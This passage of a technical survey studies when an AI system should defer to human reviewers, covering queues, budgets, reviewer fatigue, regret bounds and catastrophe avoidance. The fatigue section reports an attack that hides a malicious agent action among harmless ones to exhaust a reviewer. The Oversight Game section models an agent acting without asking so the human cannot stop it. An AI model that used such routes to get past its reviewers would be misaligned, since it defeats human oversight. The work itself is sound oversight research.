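With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many surviving rules give each answer. If at least 1,000 rules are in the minority, it asks, which eliminates at least 1,000 rules whichever answer is correct. This can happen at most 1,000 times. If the minority is smaller, it gives the majority's answer. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules survive, and the learner can avoid further mistakes by asking whenever they disagree. With 20 mistakes allowed, it can always follow the majority, because every mistake eliminates at least half of the surviving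 rules.

Cortes and colleagues note that if the learner sees the true answer in every round, the "knows what it knows" framework is a special case of the priced problem in which the penalty for a mistake is infinite. On the scale used here, β is then 0. Under this framework, some rule is always right, and the learner eventually finds it and stops asking questions. Gangrade and colleagues drop this assumption, so a system that never becomes reliable on some kind of case can keep deferring those cases forever.

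### Ordinary cases mixed with hostile ones

The same curve appears in a newer model that allows infinitely many rules. Ordinary cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an opponent can insert any number of other cases among them. The learner can't tell which cases the opponent inserted. Mistakes count on every case, but deferrals count only on ordinary ones. If the opponent inserts the halving sequence from earlier, the learner can therefore defer on those cases without adding to its deferral count.

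In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) proved that for some sets of rules, every learner must risk either about n^μ mistakes or about n^(1−μ) deferrals of ordinary cases. Balancing the two gives a lower bound of about n^(1/2) for each, but their algorithm achieved only n^(3/4). Later the same year, in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) closed this gap for opponents who fix the inserted cases in advance. For a million cases and a VC dimension of 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, this reduces each total from about 31,600 to 1,000.

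If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases, the trade-off almost disappears. Blanchard and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most 48 mistakes in a million rounds when the VC dimension is 1, and defers at most two ordinary cases on average. This requires that some rule is always right and that the learner sees the true answer in every round. Knowing the distribution would not help with the lower bound of Gangrade and colleagues, because all the cases in that argument look alike and the only uncertainty is whether the system's answers are right.

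### Setting a limit on the error rate

SCOUT, an algorithm by Baharav and colleagues, decides for each patient whether to order a test, which reveals the truth, or to predict without one. The share of wrong predictions must stay within a set limit at every point in the sequence with a chosen probability, such as 95%. SCOUT is designed to meet this requirement with as few tests as possible.

The benchmark is a policy that uses the known risk curve and mix of patients. It predicts for the patients with the lowest chance of error until the expected error rate reaches the limit, and tests everyone else. Baharav and colleagues prove that no policy that meets the limit on average needs fewer tests. The problem is a version of the fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with as much value as possible. Here the capacity is the error limit, and each untested patient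 takes up space equal to the chance of error.

SCOUT uses test results to estimate the risk curve and everyone's features to estimate the mix of patients. To allow for errors in these estimates, it applies a stricter limit than the real one and tests a wider range of patients than the estimates suggest. These margins shrink as data accumulate, and the number of tests beyond the benchmark's grows only like √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

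Besides the logistic risk curve, the proof assumes that patients are independent draws from one smooth distribution. It also assumes that the benchmark tests some fixed share of patients, because a learner that stopped testing would get no more data. Another, very restrictive assumption is that the features and their weights are scaled so that every patient's risk of disease lies between 27% and 73%. Any prediction without a test then has at least a 27% chance of being wrong, so with a 5% limit on mistakes, even the benchmark must test at least 81% of patients. Baharav and colleagues say that better confidence bounds would allow a wider range of risks.

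The simulations used two features with error limits of 5% and 10%, and eight features with a limit of 10%. SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit and rose towards it but never exceeded it. The benchmark meets the limit only on average, so it often went over.

The simulated version of SCOUT used much smaller safety margins than the theorem requires. With the theorem's margins, SCOUT would test every one of about the first 100 million patients, assuming two features spread evenly over a disc and a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The evidence for the practical version, with its smaller margins, therefore comes only from simulations on artificial data.

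### Choosing a price or a limit

An overseer can either decide how many questions one mistake is worth or set a limit on mistakes, which requires deciding what share is tolerable and how certain it must be that the share stays below the limit. The two choices lead to different behaviour when the cases change.

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each month, and the learner already knows the chance of error for each. In an ordinary month, 400 answers have a 1% chance of being wrong, 300 have a 5% chance and 300 have a 20% chance. In a hard month, the counts are 100, 200 and 700.

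| | Ordinary month: mistakes | Ordinary month: questions | Hard month: mistakes | Hard month: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, β = 0.3 | 79 | 0 | 151 | 0 |
| Limit of 5% | 50 | 145 | 50 | 505 |

With the price, mistakes nearly double in the hard month, and the overseer gets no questions that might warn of this. With the limit, the expected number of mistakes stays at 50, but the overseer has to answer three and a half times as many questions.

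A limit on mistakes also implies an offloading cost, which depends on the cases. In both months, the riskiest answers the learner acts on have a 20% chance of being wrong, so the limit has the same effect at the margin as β = 0.2. If every answer had a 4% chance of being wrong, a 5% limit would never lead to a question, however small the offloading cost.

The limit in SCOUT applies to all cases, and deferred cases count as correct. A learner that defers half of its cases can therefore be wrong on 10% of the cases it acts on and still meet a 5% limit. A learner that defers its first 10,000 cases can then act on 526 wrong answers in a row and stay within the same limit.

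## When the human's time is limited

A fixed offloading cost β is the same for the thousandth question of the day as for the first. That is reasonable only while the human has time for every question. In the example from the first section, a deferred case takes the reviewer seven minutes. A learner that defers ten cases an hour creates 70 minutes of work every hour, so after an eight-hour day the reviewer is 80 minutes behind. The learner keeps deferring at the same rate because its total cost doesn't include the wait. Feedback on whether the system was right also arrives later and later, because it comes only when the reviewer reaches the case.

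### The full price of a question

Saketos and colleagues add a queue to the problem with K confidence levels and a stable error rate at each. A deferred case joins the queue and costs a further w for every round it waits. In their tests, the reviewer finishes one waiting case per round with probability s. The queue has limited room, and when it is full, the learner has to act instead of deferring.

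Suppose an error costs 1, β is 0.25, w is 0.03 and s is 0.35. A case that joins an empty queue has a 35% chance of leaving it in the same round. On average it waits for (1 − s)/s further rounds, or about 1.86, which adds about 0.056 to its cost. A question therefore costs at least 0.306, and the highest threshold the best policy ever uses is

1 − β − w(1 − s)/s ≈ 0.694

This threshold applies to the accuracy at a confidence level, not to the score itself. With immediate reviews it would be 0.75.

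A case that joins the queue behind b others waits for b + 1 reviews, so the penalty for deferring it is β + w((b + 1)/s − 1). Each case already waiting lowers the threshold by w/s, or about 0.086.

| Cases already waiting | Price of one more question | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.306 | 0.694 |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.523 |
| 4 | 0.649 | 0.351 |
| 7 | 0.906 | 0.094 |

With seven cases waiting, the best policy acts on an answer that is 90% likely to be wrong. An overseer who worries about irreversible mistakes would probably prefer to pause such a case until someone has time for it, but the model doesn't include that option.

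The prices in the table are exact only in the last round, when no later case needs the space. In earlier rounds, a question can cost more because it may keep out a later case that needs the human more. Suppose the queue has room for one case, half of the answers have a 60% chance of being wrong, and the other half have a 40% chance. The full price of a question is then about 0.447, made up of 0.25 for the review, 0.056 for the wait and 0.142 for blocking later cases. The learner should therefore act on the answers with a 40% chance of error, even when the queue is empty, although both kinds would seem worth asking about at the price of 0.306 that leaves out blocking. Over 10,000 rounds, this policy has an expected cost of about 4,240, compared with 4,320 for deferring whenever there is room and 5,000 for never deferring.

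### How KL-PBD works

KL-PBD has to learn the accuracy at each level while it manages the queue. It knows the number of rounds n in advance. A round goes as follows:

1. The learner records the reviews that have come back and updates the share of right answers at each confidence level.
2. For each level, it finds the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given those reviews.
3. It treats these low estimates as true and works backwards from the last round to find the full price of adding a case to the queue at its current length.
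4. It defers if the estimated chance of error is higher than that price and the queue has room. Otherwise it acts.

An accuracy q is plausible after m reviews with a share a of right answers if

m × [a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln n + ln ln n

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q fits the observed share. The first part of the algorithm's name comes from it. In a run of 100,000 rounds, 39 right answers in a row are enough to lift the low estimate above 0.694. With Hoeffding's inequality, which HI-LCB uses for its margin, it would take 75 for the same degree of caution.

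Once the estimate for a level is above the highest threshold, KL-PBD never defers to the human at that level again. Unlike HI-LCB, it makes no occasional later checks, so it would not detect if the system got worse at that level.

The low estimates can also make the learner defer too little. If it underestimates the accuracy of later answers, it overestimates how much those cases will need the queue. It may then act on a case that the best policy would defer. Much of the proof shows that this effect is limited.

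Step 3 requires knowing how often each confidence level occurs and how fast the reviews are. Saketos and colleagues first assume that the learner knows both, then show that the worst-case guarantee still holds when the learner has to estimate them.

### Guarantees with a queue

Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the accuracy at every confidence level and has the same queue. Let g be the smallest nonzero accuracy gap Δ over all confidence levels, rounds and queue lengths. KL-PBD's regret is then at most of order K ln n/g. The best policy uses many different thresholds, so some level's accuracy may well lie very close to one of them, which would make g small and this bound weak. Whatever the gaps, regret is at most of order √(Kn), up to logarithmic factors.

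The late answers weaken these bounds only slightly, because the queue limits how many outcomes the learner can be missing at once. If the queue holds up to eight cases, the learner is never missing more than eight outcomes.

Saketos and colleagues also prove lower bounds on regret. Any learner that does well for every possible set of accuracies must have regret of at least order ln n when acting is strictly better at some level. With immediate reviews and β at 0.25, a level where 90% of answers are right adds at least about 2.07 × ln n to the regret in the long run, or about 24 over 100,000 rounds. KL-PBD matches this limit, including the constant, as n grows. In the worst case, every learner has regret of at least order √(Kn) if waiting has a cost or reviews are immediate.

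The constants in the upper bound are large. For 21 equally common levels, room for eight cases and the costs above, the worst-case bound over 100,000 rounds is about 22,800, or 0.23 per case, which is almost the cost of a review.

### Tests with language models

In the tests, regret was far lower. Saketos and colleagues used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, on questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exams). The score was self-consistency over 20 answers to each question. The researchers then drew 100,000 questions at random, using the costs above and an answer key in place of a human reviewer.

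KL-PBD+ is a variant that acts on less evidence. The table also includes a learner that treats the score as the true accuracy and a version of KL-PBD+ that ignores the queue until it is full.

| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Trusts the score | Ignores the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 256 | 71 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 232 | 4,985 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,579 | 5,248 |
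| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 146 | 2,228 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 529 | 21,540 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 1,501 | 21,832 |

On MedMCQA, trusting the score led to 20 times the regret of KL-PBD+ with the smaller model and about 64 times with the larger one. The score was nearly useless there. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The ratios are large partly because KL-PBD+ has so little regret. Trusting the score added at most 0.026 to the regret per question, about a tenth of the cost of a review.

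Trusting the score beat the original KL-PBD on two of the mathematics tests, where the score was informative. That advantage shrinks over longer runs because the regret from trusting the score grows in proportion to n.

Ignoring the queue was usually much worse, since a full queue of eight adds a penalty of 0.24 per round for waiting alone. The exception was the larger model on GSM8K, which was right about 95% of the time and seldom needed help.

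Another variant used plain averages instead of low estimates, and its results depended heavily on chance. With a third model on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs. Regret tended to be highest in the runs where it deferred least.

A separate simulation shows that low regret can hide problems when there are too few reviewers. It used ten confidence levels, and the system alone was right 68% of the time. The error cost was 1, β was 0.125, and the waiting cost was 0.05 per round.

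| Chance of finishing a review each round | Average threshold | Final answers that were right | Regret over 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 77.1% | 97 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 88.6% | 58 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 96.0% | 151 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 99.4% | 40 |

With the slowest reviewer, 23% of the final answers were wrong, yet regret was lower than with a reviewer four times as fast. Regret is measured against a benchmark limited by the same reviewer's speed, so it doesn't capture the harm from understaffing.

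In *Learning When to Automate*, Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) consider another way to relieve the queue. Their learner chooses how much to spend on a chatbot's attempt at each task, and a human takes over the tasks the chatbot fails to resolve. Spending more on the chatbot shortens the queue. The learner starts without information about the chatbot's success rates or the human's speed. For K types of task, its regret is of order K√n, up to logarithmic factors.

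### Posts that stay online while they wait

In content moderation, a wrong decision can keep doing harm while a post waits for review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. In their model, the platform immediately keeps or removes each new post, decides whether to send it for review, and picks which waiting post the reviewers look at next. A reviewer can reverse the decision to keep or remove a post, but every post has a limited lifetime, after which a review no longer helps.

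Moderation systems commonly send a post for review if its expected harm is close to the line between keeping and removing, which can waste reviewers' time. Suppose 90% of posts of one type do 1 unit of good per hour and the other 10% do 5 units of harm. Keeping them all is better on average than removing them all, but it loses an average of 0.5 units per post per hour compared with perfect decisions. Posts of a second type are equally likely to do 0.1 units of good or harm per hour. They are exactly on the line, but a wrong decision matters so little that the expected loss is only 0.05 units per hour. Reviewing a post of the first type is therefore worth ten times as much.

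The algorithm BACID multiplies this hourly loss by the post's lifetime and a fixed weight, and sends the post for review if the result exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. As in KL-PBD, a longer queue raises the threshold for review. Reviewers then take a post from the type with the most waiting posts, adjusted for how long each type takes to review.

BACID is given how harmful each type of post tends to be. A second version, OLBACID, learns this from the reviews. Each review also improves the keep-or-remove decision for later posts of the same type, so optimistic estimates of a review's benefit aren't enough. OLBACID therefore sends some posts for review mainly to get a label and moves them to the front of the queue. Only one such post can wait at a time, so these reviews can't use up the reviewers' time.

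The benchmark for both versions is an idealised system that knows the types, has the same capacity and reviews posts without delay. Its capacity has to be available at roughly the time posts arrive. If all posts arrived in the morning and all reviewers in the evening, a benchmark that counted only the day's total capacity could have zero loss even if every post expired before review. Lykouris and Weng avoid this by matching posts to capacity within shorter windows.

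With K types and a longest lifetime of ℓ rounds, BACID's average regret per round is of order √(Kℓ). Learning adds a term of order Kℓ/√n after n rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. For four types and a lifetime of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first term is 200, and the second is 40 after a million rounds and keeps falling. The first term never disappears, because a real queue always involves some delay. Relying only on the AI or only on humans can give an average regret of order ℓ, here 10,000. In simulations, BACID also did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

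### A fixed budget of questions

Reid and colleagues limit the total time that humans spend on questions over the whole run. A deferred case gets an immediate answer, so there is no queue, but the learner can't defer once that time is used up.

Their learner estimates how well the human and the model would do on each case, and how much of the budget the human would use. It defers if the expected improvement outweighs the use of the human's time. The weight on that time rises when the learner uses the budget faster than allowed and falls when it uses it more slowly, so in effect the learner adjusts β to make the budget last.

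Regret is measured against the best fixed policy that stays within the budget on average. If performance and cost depend roughly linearly on d features of a case, regret over n rounds is, ignoring logarithms, of order d√n times a factor that grows as the budget shrinks. The proof requires the budget to be larger than about √d × n^(3/4), which is about 15,000 for 50,000 cases with 20 features, ignoring constants. In a simulation of that size with a budget of 8,000, regret still grew more slowly than n.

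The researchers also tested the learner on recorded human decisions. In one test, 396 people had each solved ten puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a limited space. The alternative to deferring to a person was a simple algorithm that did about as well on average but was good at different puzzles. With an unlimited budget, the learner did better than either the people or the algorithm alone. Regret grew roughly as n^(2/3), faster than the theory predicts, and was substantially higher with a limited budget.

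A second test used 28,997 classifications of distorted images by 145 people. The learner did worst when it had the weaker of two image models and a budget that let it ask about only a quarter of the cases. Some people took much longer than most, and the learner couldn't predict when this would happen, so it used its budget badly. Both tests replayed recorded answers, so they couldn't test whether the learner's questions would tire people.

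### People who differ or are absent

In a single-queue model, all reviewers are interchangeable. Duy and colleagues let the learner choose among several people or other models, whose availability changes from round to round. The learner can also answer by itself, and must when none of them is available. It sees only whether the answer it used was right. This means it finds out about its own mistakes, unlike under deferral-only feedback, but not what the people or models it didn't ask would have said.

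Regret is measured against the best fixed rule that gives each possible answer and each person a linear score and picks the highest-scoring one available. The regret bound is of order n^(2/3), or √n under an additional condition on the scores. It also grows as the 3/2 power of the total number of answers and people, so going from 10 answers and 5 people to 10 answers and 20 people multiplies the main part of the bound by about 2.8.

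The learner explores by choosing at random among the available people and its own possible answers. This can cause mistakes, unlike HIL-N's random checks, which only take time. With 10 possible answers, 3 people available and an exploration rate of 5%, the learner gives a random answer in about 385 of 10,000 rounds, and about 346 of those answers are wrong. An overseer should not allow this exploration where a mistake is irreversible.

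The guarantee allows a person's accuracy to change over time, for example late in a shift. But the whole sequence of changes has to be fixed in advance, so the theory doesn't cover a person who becomes less accurate because the learner asked too many questions.

### Reviewers who tire

KL-PBD's price for a question depends on how many cases are waiting, not on how many the reviewer has already handled. If the queue is empty, the thousandth question has the same price as the first, even though the reviewer may be exhausted by then.

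*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a person who tires while reviewing an AI agent's actions, such as deleting files or deploying code. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for a certain number of reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A language model scores the risk of 125 actions, 83 of which need a human's approval or should never run. The system sends actions that score above a threshold to the reviewer.

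| Reviews before tiring | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the system escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, the system is safest when it asks the reviewer about fewer than all of its actions, because too many questions make the reviewer less reliable. Suppose the reviewer has started to tire and the next action has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Asking about it stops at most 0.05 dangerous actions on average, but makes the reviewer two percentage points less likely to catch each later one. If three dangerous actions are still to come, about 0.06 more of them get through on average, which is more than the question could have stopped.

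An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind many harmless ones. With a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews, a system that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that escalates 26% of them resists the attack until there are about 100 harmless actions.

These results come from an assumed fatigue curve, not measurements of real reviewers. Turan acknowledges this and notes that the peak follows directly from the assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, while a real one can take a break. The high share of dangerous actions that get through is partly due to a small, deliberately difficult set of examples. The simulation is a good reason to measure fatigue, but operators can't use it to determine how many questions are too many.

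Fatigue can also mislead the learner. Suppose the system is wrong 40% of the time at some level, and a tired reviewer approves half of the wrong answers. The learner then observes an error rate of only 20%. With the costs used for KL-PBD above, it would act on every later case at that level after about 490 such reviews. A rested reviewer would have been worth asking, but the learner no longer gets the reviews it needs to correct its estimate.

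Turan describes fatigue as well documented among security analysts who face large numbers of alerts, but knows of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. An operator could measure one by planting cases with known answers among the real ones and comparing the reviewer's error rate early and late in a shift. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed errors from 5% to 10% would require about 430 planted errors in each period. At five per period each day, the test would last nearly three months.

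## What sublinear regret promises an overseer

Sublinear regret means that, over a long enough run, the learner's average extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight shrinks towards zero. The overseer doesn't have to trust the system's confidence scores for this to hold. If the scores are inflated, the learner moves to a higher threshold. If they are unrelated to which answers are right, it learns whether always deferring or never deferring gives the lower loss.

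Total regret still grows, but the bound on regret per case falls from 0.047 over 10,000 cases to 0.0047 over a million for the faster deferral-only learner derived earlier.

With linear regret, the regret per case would never fall like this. Suppose it stays at 0.03 and β is 0.3. An unnecessary question adds 0.3 to regret, and acting on a wrong answer instead of asking adds 0.7. The learner could then be asking needlessly in about 10% of all cases, or making an avoidable error in about 4% of them, and that share would persist however many questions the human answered.

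### The best threshold may be poor

As the eight-round example showed, the best fixed threshold may itself be bad. If the system is wrong on 25% of cases whatever its score, and β is 0.3, the best threshold never defers and lets through about 250 wrong answers in every 1,000 cases.

Suppose a better score splits the same cases into two equal groups, with error rates of 5% and 45%. The best threshold defers the second group, which lowers the average cost from 0.25 to 0.175, and the learner acts on only about 25 wrong answers per 1,000 cases. A learner that only adjusts a threshold on the old score could never get its average cost this low, even though its regret per case would still tend to zero.

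Saketos and colleagues note that their benchmark sorts answers into the same confidence levels as their learner, so regret excludes any loss from levels that are too coarse. An overseer therefore needs an estimate of the benchmark's cost as well as a regret bound. The random checks in HIL-N can provide that estimate because they sample the system's answers at every score.

### Bad stretches within a good total

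A regret bound limits total regret over all rounds but doesn't guarantee good performance in any particular week. A regret of 1,000 over a million cases averages only 0.001 per case. But with β at 0.3, a learner could incur all of it in the first few days by acting on about 1,430 wrong answers in a row.

HIL-F is a concern in the early rounds because it may act on answers before it has any evidence about what the scores mean. HI-LCB and KL-PBD avoid this by asking questions first.

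An overseer can require any learner to start by deferring every case to a human. Deferring the first 1,000 cases adds at most 300 to the regret when β is 0.3, and the learner can use the outcomes of those cases to set its initial weights. Regret stays sublinear as long as this opening period grows more slowly than the total number of cases.

Adaptive regret is a stricter measure that also covers later stretches. It is the highest regret over any unbroken run of cases, so a bad month counts in full even if the learner did well in all the other months.

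### When the cases change

A single threshold for the whole run is a weak standard if the cases change. In an earlier example, HIL-N kept acting on most cases for about 150,000 rounds after the system's error rate jumped, without breaking its regret bound. The guarantee that Duy and colleagues prove allows for changing cases but still has this weakness, because it compares the learner with one fixed rule.

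The remedy is a benchmark that can also change. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) defines dynamic regret as the learner's total cost minus that of a sequence of choices that may change every round. It also notes that no learner can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret in the worst case. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability 0.3, independently of its score, and β is 0.3. A benchmark that may change its threshold every round defers every wrong answer and no others, so every learner incurs 0.21 more cost per case on average, as it did against the halving adversary.

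So the benchmark needs a limit on how often it can change. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) uses the best sequence with at most S switches, which gives ordinary regret when S = 0. The learner doesn't know when the switches will come, so *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold for every possible way of dividing up the run.

This stronger guarantee has a price. Herbster and Warmuth developed two algorithms for it more than 25 years ago. According to *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019), their regret over n rounds with N candidates is of order √(Sn log(Nn/S)). For a million cases and 256 thresholds, leaving out constants:

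| Switches allowed | Regret | Regret per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,350 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 4,400 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 13,100 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 38,400 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 111,600 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 318,600 | 0.32 |

When β is 0.3, always deferring has a cost of 0.3 per case, so a bound of this size is useless if the best threshold changes every hundred cases.

One of the two algorithms, fixed share, slightly modifies exponential weights. After each round, it takes a tiny fraction of every threshold's weight and divides the total equally among all the thresholds. This prevents any threshold's weight from falling so low that it takes a very long time to recover. In the earlier example, with full feedback and settings suited to ten switches in a million cases, the thresholds that defer would catch up in about 2,300 rounds instead of 150,000.

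Under deferral-only feedback, the learner also has to keep checking answers it would otherwise act on. Suppose the system is always right, except that ten times in a million cases all its answers become wrong until a check finds an error. Checking a right answer wastes 0.3. If the learner checks each answer with probability ε, it acts on about 1/ε wrong answers after each change, and each of those wastes 0.7. Total waste is lowest when ε is about 0.5%, and the learner then makes about 4,800 checks and still acts on about 2,100 wrong answers. It can never stop checking or let its checks become as rare as HI-LCB's.

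A count of switches describes gradual changes badly. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* gives bounds that depend instead on path length, the total distance the benchmark moves. These bounds are for convex costs, but the cost of a threshold jumps at every score. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* links the two approaches by replacing a moving benchmark with a random sequence that has few switches and matches it on average.

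A bound on adaptive regret, the largest regret over any stretch of cases, also limits regret against a benchmark that changes over time. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) points out that if regret is at most R over every stretch, then regret against a benchmark with S switches is at most (S + 1) × R.

### Mistakes that end everything

Adding up costs assumes that enough good decisions can make up for a bad one. If an error is as bad as a million questions, β is 0.000001, and deferring all 10,000 cases costs 0.01 in total. The HIL-F bound of 167 for the same run would allow more than 160 such errors. If no number of questions could outweigh an error, the scale from 0 to 1 would not work.

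A tiny average risk is also too high when one mistake ends the run. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe per round leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, therefore replaces the sum of costs with a product. In each round, the learner's action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, assuming none has happened yet. The product of these chances over all rounds is the learner's overall chance of avoiding it.

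The model represents the overseer as a mentor with a fixed policy. When the learner asks, the mentor shows what to do in the current case. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The aim is for regret to tend to zero as the planned run gets longer, while the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Ordinary sublinear regret is far too weak to ensure that a learner avoids catastrophe. Suppose the learner adds a risk of 0.01 in each of n = 10,000 rounds. Its total added risk is 100, or √n, which would count as a good result in the earlier sections. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most e^(−100), which is practically zero.

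The learner sees the mentor's answers but never observes the risks. To learn anything about new cases, it needs an assumption that Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalization. Under this assumption, if the mentor's answer was right for one case, using it in a similar case adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases. For example, two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably need the same response.

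### Why asking for help isn't always enough

Even with a perfectly safe mentor and this assumption, the problem is impossible in general. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret tends to 1. In the worst case, the learner is therefore almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

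The proof represents each case as a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe. The other action has no risk at the section's edges and a small risk in the middle, so local generalization holds. But an answer about one section gives the learner no information about the others.

Suppose there are a million cases, 1,000 questions and about 31,600 sections, with L equal to 1. The learner asks no questions in more than 30,000 of the sections, so it chooses wrongly about half the time there. Each wrong action adds an average risk of about 0.000008, and nearly 500,000 wrong actions add up to about 3.8. The learner then has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor has a 100% chance.

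The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of cases. With too few sections, the learner could ask about all of them. With as many sections as cases, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the total risk would stay below L/2.

### Few mistakes, each with a small risk

The construction needs a mentor whose policy can change arbitrarily from one section to the next. The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of rules that is simple enough to learn. As in ordinary online learning, the set must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the cases are smoothed.

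The algorithm keeps exponential weights over a finite set of rules that approximates the known set. A round goes as follows:

1. With a fixed probability, the learner asks the mentor and uses the answer to update the weights.
2. Otherwise, it draws a rule according to the weights and looks at the action that rule proposes.
3. It searches its memory of unfamiliar cases for the nearest one where the mentor took the same action.
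4. If that case is too far away, it asks the mentor and adds the new case to its memory. If the case is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

The random questions limit how often the proposed action differs from the mentor's. The distance test limits the risk when they differ, because the mentor took the proposed action in a similar case. The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes times the largest risk per mistake.

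For a million cases, each described by a single number, with L equal to 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total is at most about 0.01. The learner asks at random in 10% of rounds. The distance test adds only about 10,000 questions, because any two cases that count as unfamiliar must be at least 0.0001 apart if the learner correctly proposed the same action for both.

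The guarantee weakens quickly when more numbers are needed to describe a case:

| Numbers describing a case | Cases | Added chance of catastrophe | Share of cases with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1 million | 52% | 72% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 37% | 61% |

A run planned to be longer has less added risk because the learner applies a stricter distance test from the start. Risk still accumulates during the run, so an overseer can't leave a system planned for a million cases running for a billion under the same guarantee.

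The learner is also only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe in it. The model fixes the mentor's policy, so it leaves out fatigue, which matters when the learner asks 100,000 questions.

### When an action changes what comes next

The model so far compares the learner's performance with the mentor's on the same cases. But an agent that deletes a database also changes every later case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to environments where actions have permanent effects and nobody can reset the system.

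The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why learning by trial and error fails when a mistake can be permanent. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't tell beforehand which is which, and if it picks the wrong one, it can never recover.

Some definitions of regret miss this failure because they compare the learner with a better policy only in the situations the learner reaches. Once the learner is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so its regret stops growing. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with the mentor, which starts from the same place and follows its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret over n rounds is n − 1.

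Their algorithm again follows a standard learner in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. The proof splits regret into two parts, one for reaching worse situations than the mentor and one for choosing worse actions in them. Over a run of n rounds, the added chance of leaving the mentor's path stays below some small r. Leaving it can reduce the reward by at most 1 in each later round, so the first part of the regret is at most about nr. If r tends to zero as n grows, this part grows more slowly than n.

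Over n rounds, regret and the number of questions are both of order n^((2k+1)/(2k+2)) when k numbers describe each situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, each is about 31,600 for a million rounds with k = 1. With k = 10, each is about 534,000, so the agent would ask for help in more than half of the rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are barely sublinear when k is large, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions.

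They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must measure the similarity of situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and nobody can do that. It must also know a set of rules that contains the mentor's policy, and observe everything relevant about the situation. These conditions are hard to meet for an agent working in a company's software, where a harmless command and a disastrous one may differ by a single character.

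### Whose costs the learner minimises

A regret bound helps the overseer only if the learner minimises the overseer's costs. The error price that Bachar and colleagues used for content moderation left out harm to viewers, so a learner could have low regret and still serve viewers badly. An AI agent might also have its own reward, in which asking a question counts only as a delay.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, ask when an agent's interest in acting alone matches the human's. A pretrained policy proposes an action at each step. The agent chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

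| | The human trusts | The human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| The agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the system down |

The human therefore can't stop an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule so they could study what would make an agent ask voluntarily.

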